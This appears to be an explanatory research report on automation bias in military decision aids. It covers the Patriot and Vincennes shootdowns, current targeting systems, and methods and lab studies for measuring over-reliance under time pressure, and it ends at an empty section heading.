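# Testing for automation bias in military exercises under stress and time pressure

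## What is automation bias, and why do armed forces test for it?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to wait for its alerts, when the available evidence should lead a person to do otherwise. Much of the early evidence came from aircraft cockpits. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Armed forces test for automation bias because similar software now helps soldiers decide what to shoot at, sometimes in a minute or less.

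Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as when an air-defence crew fires on a friendly aircraft because the system has labelled it a missile. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a soldier watching a camera feed does not report a plainly visible drone because the detection software has not marked it.

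Jovchevski and colleagues count neither error as automation bias unless the person had contrary evidence available. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction exhibits the bias if his instruments show the discrepancy, but not if he has no such evidence. They also distinguish a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. In their view, errors that stem from an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias at all. That exclusion is awkward for military testing, since overload and short deadlines are the conditions armed forces most need to know about. Still, it reflects a real difficulty, because evidence on a screen that nobody had time to read was barely available.

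Automation bias is distinct from complacency, which is lax monitoring of a system that has worked well so far. Complacency can last for years without causing an error. The US Army's experience with Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is an example. Hawley (2017) worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. His *Patriot Wars* describes how Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 led to self-congratulation, then complacency, then unwarranted reliance on its automatic mode.

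Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. Hawley gives the example of operators who distrust the system and hold it back during a mass missile attack that is too fast and too large for them to handle themselves.

### What the software does

A decision-support system filters information or recommends an action, but a person makes the decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists the military uses: distinguishing friendly from enemy forces, routing units, allocating supplies, prioritizing medical care and generating courses of action. A course of action is a proposed plan, which might specify the aircraft, weapon, target and route for an attack.

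How much the software leaves to the person varies, and four levels matter for testing.

| Level | What the software does | How over-reliance does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes options that fail some criterion, such as aircraft out of range | The best option never appears, and nobody goes looking for it |
| Ranking | Orders the options from best to worst | The person stops reading at the top of the list |
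| Recommending | Puts forward one option for approval | The person approves it without checking |
| Acting unless vetoed | Carries out its own choice if nobody stops it | The person does not intervene in time |

Doing nothing counts as consent only at the last level, and a system at that level is no longer decision support in the strict sense. Patriot can work at either of the two highest levels. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. The level probably also affects how strong the bias is. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's analysis.

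### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units in that campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The conditions made such mistakes likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but the campaign had no such attacks.

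The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night, and its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery then sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) signal, an automatic radio challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure in its equipment that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

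The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The battery could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It also had no codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft were using.

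The F/A-18 was lost in a different way, according to Hawley's 2017 account. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that the automatic mode could not fire before someone had taken a second look. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker found the F/A-18.

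Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory calls this automation bias. The general who requested the study had complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation", but Hawley warns against putting much of the blame on the operators. Operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, but this finding never reached operator training. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes accidents of this kind to flaws in software development and acquisition. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and the speed of automated action were probably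 enough to cause the Tornado's loss, though other systems might have prevented it. The Defense Science Board thought there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

Whether the Tornado case was automation bias depends on what evidence the crew had that the system was wrong. By the Ministry of Defence's account they had very little, since the track met every criterion, the IFF challenge went unanswered, and the battery could not see the wider air picture. But Jovchevski and colleagues, relying on a 2004 paper by Cummings, write that operators had noticed that some displays were wrong and complied anyway. If so, this was automation bias in its strong form. If not, the crew trusted a system that their own army had given them no reason to doubt, and the fault lies mainly with training and design.

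The F/A-18 case fits even less well. The tactical director did not accept a recommendation to fire; he either did not know or had forgotten what the automatic mode would do. An Army board found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, which would bring the case closer to an omission error, but Hawley regards that finding as hindsight.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew did not use the correct data held in Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar, computers and displays. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the Aegis tapes. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a code of the kind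 that civilian aircraft use, but the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The F-14 label came from an operator's error. He selected the airliner's track as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, but left his IFF equipment receiving signals from the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The reported descent had no basis in the data. The airliner was at about 12,950 feet when the first missile launched, but several of the ship's crew remembered 7,800. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without checking them, although his console would have shown the aircraft climbing.

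Captain Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, while he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. Navy medical specialists advised the investigators that stress and fixation on the task may have led one operator to unconsciously distort data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The senior investigator concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer system alone. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

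The inquiry does not support as strong a reading as that of Kahn and colleagues, who treat the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. When Admiral Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry, he pointed out that Aegis had never been meant to identify types of aircraft and that this was left to human judgment. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. So the crew had no automated advice to reject. They misread or ignored the data and believed one another, and the mistake about the F-14 began when an operator matched a machine readout to the wrong aircraft.

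The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe doubted that it settled the decision, while General Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crist also proposed that battle simulations measure how overload and stress affect participants. The Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress after the shootdown.

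The Army's handling of Patriot and the Navy's handling of Aegis make it hard to blame automation bias on the technology itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices in training and doctrine can introduce the bias.

### Use in current wars, and what states have promised

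Patriot and Aegis track aircraft and missiles. Newer aids search large bodies of intelligence data for possible targets. The Maven Smart System, a US platform, uses computer vision and other machine learning to help find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. They cite press reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and US forces struck thousands of targets in a short period.

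It is much less clear how critically people review the output of such systems. Outsiders can establish little about this, as shown by the argument over Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports said operators had only seconds for each target. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if people had no time to verify, the resulting errors came from wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably incorrect, and that the approvals reflected confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that legal and ethical writers often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence and overlook algorithm aversion.

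Governments have begun to address automation bias in international texts. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and so reduce the risk of automation bias. A UN Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons, and the May 2025 version called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible.

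That second text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records only provisional consensus, on the understanding that no part is settled until the whole text is. It is also narrower, because it concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target themselves, which on its face leaves out an aid like Maven. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that 128 states would discuss whether to adopt a non-binding text by consensus. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. The group's mandate was due to end that year, and a review conference of the parent convention was scheduled for November.

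### Kinds of test

Promises to reduce automation bias are hard to keep without measuring it. Having a person oversee the machine does not guarantee that the bias is avoided, and Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that it can create a false sense of security. Accident inquiries begin only after the harm is done, and as the Patriot and Vincennes cases show, they can fail to establish what people knew and why they acted. In a test, staff can deliberately insert a wrong recommendation and score the response against a known answer.

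Tests can reveal faults before a war, but this is of limited use if nobody acts on them. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board noted that the IFF system's poor performance in Iraq had already appeared in many training exercises, and was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

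Four kinds of test recur in the research on military decision aids:

- In a live exercise, real people operate real equipment in the field against a simulated enemy.
- In a simulated exercise, real people make decisions at simulated equipment or in a simulated battle.
- In a wargame, players take the parts of commanders or governments and make decisions in an unfolding scenario, usually against an opposing team and without moving any forces.
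- In a survey experiment, respondents read a scenario and answer questions about it, while the researchers vary some detail at random, such as whether the advice comes from an algorithm or a human analyst.

A survey experiment is by far the quickest of these to run. The 236 West Point cadets in the one by Kahn and colleagues took a median of 12 minutes to complete it.

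## How can a test separate automation bias from sensible reliance?

A high rate of agreement with an aid does not show automation bias, because following a good aid is usually right. If 95% of an aid's recommendations are correct, an operator who accepts all of them will be right 95% of the time. Agreement also does not show that the aid influenced the operator. If someone sorting aircraft into "hostile" and "friendly" is right 88% of the time without ever looking at the same aid, they will still agree with it in about 84% of cases, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's.

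Agreement figures from real use are hard to interpret for the same reason. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, software that officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether a prison inmate will reoffend. Officials depart from its rating 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend. These figures do not by themselves show that officials rely on it too much, because the first covers all ratings and the second covers only the high ones. If most ratings are "low" and correct, officials could have good reason to agree with nearly all of them.

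A test has to split the cases by whether the advice was right, which gives four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance, the error that algorithm aversion produces |
| Advice is wrong | Commission error | Correct override |

An agreement rate counts how often operators follow the aid, whether the aid is right or wrong. Automation bias can appear only when the aid is wrong, which happens in one case in twenty if the aid is 95% reliable. Testers therefore use seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations or missing alerts that they introduce on purpose, knowing the right answer.

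A test also needs an unaided baseline, because people make mistakes without AI too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in only 38 to 40% of cases. That could mean severe automation bias, but some of the participants who went wrong might have done so without the advice. The baseline also helps show whether people had contrary evidence they could have checked. If people working without the AI nearly always get a case right in the same amount of time, the evidence was available and they could interpret it.

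### Errors that the advice causes

The simplest measure of the harm from wrong advice is the excess commission error:

Excess commission error = P(error given wrong advice) − P(error given no advice)

Suppose soldiers identifying aircraft make errors in 12% of cases unaided, 4% when an aid gives right advice and 30% when it gives wrong advice. Wrong advice then raises the error rate by 18 percentage points. But if the aid is right 90% of the time, the total error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30%, or 6.6%, little more than half the unaided rate. So an aid can both create bias and improve results. With these error rates, it would help on average if it were right more than about 69% of the time, though people would probably treat such an unreliable aid differently.

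Averaging errors treats every mistake as equally serious, but commanders would not. An aid that prevents many harmless misidentifications but causes a few shootdowns of friendly aircraft could reduce the total number of errors and still be unacceptable.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in face matching. Its 94 participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, sometimes unaided and sometimes with advice from an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. The advice improved accuracy overall, but when it was wrong, people did worse than the unaided baseline. However, the wrong advice came from the algorithm's real mistakes, on only 14 of 192 pairs, and those pairs may have been harder for people too. The fairest baseline for a case with wrong advice is the same case,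 or an equally difficult one, without advice.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathologists and other pathology staff estimate the share of tumour cells in the same 20 tissue images twice, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. Participants abandoned 38 correct judgments after wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones after right advice. By this count the advice did more harm than good, even though the average estimate moved closer to the truth.

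Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7%, or 38 of 560 aided judgments. Those 560 include every case where the advice was right and no commission error was possible, so the rate among cases where such an error was possible must be higher. Some of the 38 changes may also have been unrelated to the advice, since people who estimate the same image twice do not always give the same answer. A second unaided round would have shown how often people change their answers without advice.

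### Alarms and silence

Omission errors need a measure of their own, because the person is responding to the absence of an alert:

Excess omission error = P(miss given a target and a silent aid) − P(miss given a target and no aid)

Suppose soldiers watching a camera feed miss 10% of drones unaided, and 25% of equally visible drones when detection software is running but fails to mark them. The excess miss rate is 15 percentage points. The drones have to be equally visible because software tends to miss faint or distant targets, which people also tend to miss.

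Researchers often call acting on alarms "compliance" and trusting the aid's silence "reliance", although much of the literature on AI advice uses "reliance" for both. A soldier can show one without the other. One who reacts to every alarm but keeps scanning the feed between alarms complies a great deal and hardly relies on silence. Another may have learned from many false alarms to ignore them, yet still assume that no alarm means no target. A test whose only planted errors are false alarms would miss the second soldier's problem. To detect it, testers have to insert targets that the aid does not mark and record when each one was visible.

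### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates two sources of error. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion (c) measures how far they lean towards one answer. Both come from the hit rate H, here the share of hostile aircraft that the person calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of friendly aircraft that the person calls hostile:

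d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(88%) is about 1.17. A criterion of 0 means that the person leans toward neither answer, and a negative criterion means that they lean toward answering "hostile".

This calculation assumes that the soldiers in the example above err equally often on hostile and friendly aircraft. Unaided, their H is 88% and their F is 12%, which gives a d′ of 2.35 and a c of 0. When the aid's answer is "hostile", H rises to 96% and F to 30%, which gives a d′ of 2.28 and a c of −0.61. The soldiers can tell the aircraft apart about as well as before, but they are now more inclined to give the aid's answer.

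The soldiers should lean toward the aid's advice to some extent. If half of all aircraft are hostile and the aid is 90% reliable, an aircraft it labels "hostile" is nine times as likely to be hostile as friendly, so a sensible person needs less evidence from the screen to agree. An ideal observer with the soldiers' sensitivity, who considered both kinds of error equally bad, would set c at −0.93. This observer would err in about 40% of the cases with wrong advice and under 2% of the others, or 5.6% overall. By that standard the soldiers, with their 30% and 6.6%, follow the aid too little.

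The answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If shooting a friendly aircraft were nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through, the ideal observer would move c back to 0 when the aid labelled an aircraft hostile, and would shoot at only 12% of the friendly aircraft wrongly given that label. The soldiers' 30% would then be serious over-reliance. So excess commission error measures the mistakes that wrong advice causes, but whether those mistakes were unreasonable depends on the aid's reliability, the clarity of the evidence and the harm each kind of error does.

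Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting wrong advice in easy cases. If people working alone err only 1% of the time, the ideal observer that treats both kinds of error as equally serious errs in about 3% of the cases where the advice is wrong, and a rate of 30% would plainly be automation bias. Agudo and colleagues took this approach in the second of two experiments on judging criminal defendants, using only testimonies that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence.

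*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) used signal detection to compare people's performance with several statistical models. Participants looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, with and without a 93% reliable aid. Their results came closest to the worst-performing model, in which a person defers to the aid half the time. In the aircraft example, a person who deferred at random half the time would err in 56% of the wrong-advice cases and 11% of all cases, which is hardly better than working alone. The result shows how much of an aid's benefit people can lose, although it does not prove that the screeners deferred at random.

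### Relying on the aid and on oneself

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is that people should agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that a person may agree with correct advice only because they had already reached the same answer. The researchers therefore record a first answer before showing the advice, and calculate two ratios from the cases where that answer differs from the advice. The table lists these ratios with the simpler measures defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and a combined ratio from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024).

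| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the aid ÷ all answers |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the aid's answer ÷ all initial disagreements |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final answers after a disagreement ÷ all initial disagreements |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice |
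| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR) |

Schemmer and colleagues tried their ratios on 200 people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Without explanations of the advice, participants kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time (RSR) and gave up a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time (RAIR). This means they gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Dividing the average switching rates gives an appropriate reliance ratio of 1.05, so participants could barely tell good advice from bad, despite the high RSR. For people who also saw which words had influenced the AI, the ratio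 was 1.27.

However, the task was poorly suited to detecting automation bias. Participants were right only about 55% of the time on their own, so many of their correct first answers must have been lucky guesses, and a person who abandons a guess is not ignoring evidence.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten judged reliance from final answers, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios and two used another scheme. When a person's first answer and the aid's advice are both wrong and the person keeps their answer, studies that judge from final answers count this as over-reliance, while the ratios exclude it. Excluding it avoids blaming the aid for the person's own mistake, but ignores that wrong advice may have confirmed the person's answer and stopped them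 from checking further.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging each decision by how it turned out. They start from the switch fraction and compare it with how often a perfectly rational decision-maker would take the aid's side, given the same information. Then they divide the person's shortfall in score into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ (R − R0)

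Discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ (R − R0)

B is the person's actual score, and R is the best expected score from choosing case by case between one's own answer and the aid's. Rm is the best possible score for someone who sides with the aid as often as the person did. R0 is the score from always following the aid or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better. Reliance loss therefore comes from following the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

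Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the advice too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly, and most of their loss came from following it in the wrong cases. Telling such people to trust the aid less would do little good. They would need to know where it fails, as Patriot crews needed to know which kinds of track their system tended to misclassify. This calculation would be hard to make in a small exercise, because estimating R takes many decisions and is difficult when every case is different.

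### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

RAIR and RSR require a decision-first design, in which people give an answer, see the advice and may then revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis found such designs in 20 of their 22 studies, and Kahn and colleagues used one with the West Point cadets. In an advice-first design, people see the case and the recommendation together, as they would on most military consoles.

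Asking people to decide before they see the aid's advice may suppress the bias the test is meant to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked through a case are mentally prepared and may hold on to their first answer. The evidence is mixed. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier findings that people follow wrong advice less after committing to an answer of their own. Its own experiment found no such reduction when the AI explained why its answer was better than the person's. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study of predictions about re-arrest and found that people who decided first followed the aid at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

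Agudo and colleagues compared the two orders. In their first experiment, 150 people judged three defendants from witness testimonies, and in the last case the supposed AI system contradicted the testimonies. Among participants who judged this case before seeing the advice, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. This gap shows that wrong advice impairs judgment, but it doesn't show that deciding first protects people from it. Once the advice was on the screen, 43.2% of the decision-first group and 34.2% of the advice-first group answered correctly, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second experiment, with 260 participants and nine cases, 21.1% of the decision-first group and 24.2% of the advice-first group accepted wrong advice at least once, again no reliable difference.

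Counting only the people who accepted the wrong advice would understate the harm in the first experiment. After seeing the advice, 10 of the 74 people in the decision-first group accepted it, 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, and 32 had the right answer, down from 49 before. A military test that counted only full acceptance of a wrong label would likewise miss an operator who moved from "friendly" to "unknown".

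For a console that labels a track as soon as it appears, the closer match is a test that shows participants the advice first and compares them with a separate unaided group. This measures the group's excess error, but not which individuals would have been right on their own. Rosbach and colleagues avoided some of this problem by having participants judge each image alone, then see it with the advice two weeks later. Testers can also run both orders, with the advice before or after a first judgement, and report the difference, as Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) did in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays.

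### Checking behaviour and stated trust

A person who follows wrong advice may have missed the contrary evidence, which is the weak form of automation bias, or seen it and disregarded it, which is the strong form. The final answer is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, testers can log which displays the person opens, track their gaze and time how long they spend checking.

A log shows that information was on the screen, and gaze data show that someone looked at it, but neither shows that the person understood it. A quick check may reflect skill or carelessness. Having to click to open each piece of evidence may itself discourage checking, so the unaided group should use the same interface. An aid is meant to reduce checking somewhat, so a reduction is a warning sign only when people check less than the aid's known error rate and the stakes would justify.

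What people look at also matters. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. A soldier who spends a long time reading an aid's justification for a label may not have checked the label against the radar data.

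Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect and the weakest. In the same study, people's stated reliance on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it explained about 18% of the variation. It explained only 7% of the variation in their use of the AI's explanations. Following advice is not in itself an error, so even the higher figure is weak evidence about automation bias. Schemmer and colleagues measured more relevant behaviour. They found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept right advice that corrected them, but also more likely to give in to wrong advice. Both effects were statistically significant but tiny, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 for accepting right advice (RAIR) and −0.05 for resisting wrong advice (RSR).

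One reason for the weak link between reported trust and reliance is that people answer questionnaires about a system in general but decide case by case whether to follow it. They can also rely on a system they distrust when they have nothing better. Raees and Papangelis note that people may report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

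## Does time pressure make people follow wrong automated advice in the laboratory?

One of the best-known experiments on automation bias did not vary how much time people had. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red.

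Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The aided students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. They still missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% in the unaided group, an excess omission error of 38 percentage points.

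Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The experiment has no figure for students without the aid on these six events, so the excess commission error is unknown. But the instruments were not very hard to read, since students without the aid responded correctly to 82% of the 88 ordinary events.

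Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Unaided students did better on the events the aid failed to announce. The abstract of the 1999 article gives the impression that they did better overall, because it says that people without automation outperformed those with it.

A second experiment in the NASA report tested ways to reduce the errors. Its 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no difference, nor did being ordered to verify every instruction or seeing the word "Verify" on the screen. Only a briefing that described both kinds of error helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just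 as many unannounced events.

The students were busy, because the joystick task never stopped and a gauge in the red returned to normal after ten seconds. But they all had the same ten seconds, so neither experiment can show whether more time would have led to fewer errors.

Later studies, which also did not vary the time available, found effects of similar size. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells. On the samples the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice made errors 32 to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, some with wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%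 among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

### Ranked advice for Tomahawk controllers

A test for the US Navy found signs of the same problem in a weapons task. The Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight, and the designers had to decide how much the software should recommend. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to choose a missile for a newly discovered target. Each student chose once with the table alone and once with icons showing an algorithm's ranking of three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the algorithm's recommendation was wrong because it could not take a piece of intelligence into account.

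The ranking made students faster, but not more accurate overall. Students who received a wrong recommendation gave more wrong answers than those who received a right one (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain took this as a warning and left the ranking out of the next prototype, which would list the available missiles and leave the choice to the controller.

The paper's evidence for automation bias is weaker than the design decision suggests. Students who received the wrong recommendation also received an extra piece of intelligence, which may have made their problem harder, and the paper does not report how students did on that version without a recommendation. The p-value comes from a McNemar test, which is meant for paired answers, but different students saw the right and wrong recommendations. Helpers timed each decision with a stopwatch, but the experiment did not compare a short deadline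 with a long one.

### Why a deadline might matter

People who are short of time cope mainly by working faster, concentrating on the information that seems most important, or skipping some of it, according to research summarised by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. As the deadline gets tighter, working faster is less likely to be enough. People may also fall back on a familiar method even when a better one exists.

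When an aid has already supplied an answer, checking it is an obvious step to skip. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) adds that short deadlines and competing tasks leave people fewer mental resources for deciding whether to rely on the aid, so they decide by intuition.

But a deadline could also make people use an aid less. Reading advice takes time, and someone who reverts to a familiar method may never consult the aid. In the experiment by Boussemart and colleagues, several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation when their orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

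Time pressure could lower accuracy, increase use of the aid, or increase acceptance of wrong advice, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. People in a hurry may make more mistakes of their own without relying on the aid any more than before. They may also use a good aid more and become more accurate as a result.

To test whether a deadline makes automation bias worse, an experiment needs wrong advice and an unaided baseline under both time limits:

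Effect of the deadline on bias = excess commission error with little time − excess commission error with ample time

Suppose people err in 30% of the wrong-advice cases when they have ten seconds and in 40% when they have five. If their error rate without advice also rises, from 10% to 20%, then wrong advice adds 20 percentage points under both limits, and the shorter deadline has made people worse at the task without increasing their automation bias.

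### Accuracy

Short deadlines usually make people less accurate, though an automated aid sometimes prevents this. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people search X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. The shorter limit reduced performance with and without an aid when the advice came before the search, but only for people working alone when the advice came after it. The shorter limit did not improve performance in either experiment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

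In a similar test at the same Berlin laboratory, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, split 45 novices into two groups, one with five seconds per image and the other with ten. Everyone did half the trials alone and half with an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, and the aid did not narrow the gap.

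The five-second group missed more weapons, and a signal detection analysis showed that they were more reluctant to report a threat. The scoring may explain part of this, because the program counted a failure to answer in time as "no threat". The aid raised eight false alarms for every weapon it missed, so the group's greater reluctance was in the opposite direction from the aid's usual error.

A highly reliable aid can keep time pressure from hurting performance. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people worse at telling whether an image contained a target when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. They also searched less of the image under time pressure and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed recommendations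 without checking them thoroughly. Even so, people with the aid never did as well as the aid alone, so they must have overruled some of its correct advice.

Experts show a similar but weaker pattern. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Without AI advice, the countdown increased the average error in the estimated share of tumour cells from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With advice, the error rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points, which was not a statistically significant change. The interaction between advice and countdown was not significant either (p = 0.46), so these results don't show that the AI protected the experts from the effects of haste.

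### Use of the aid

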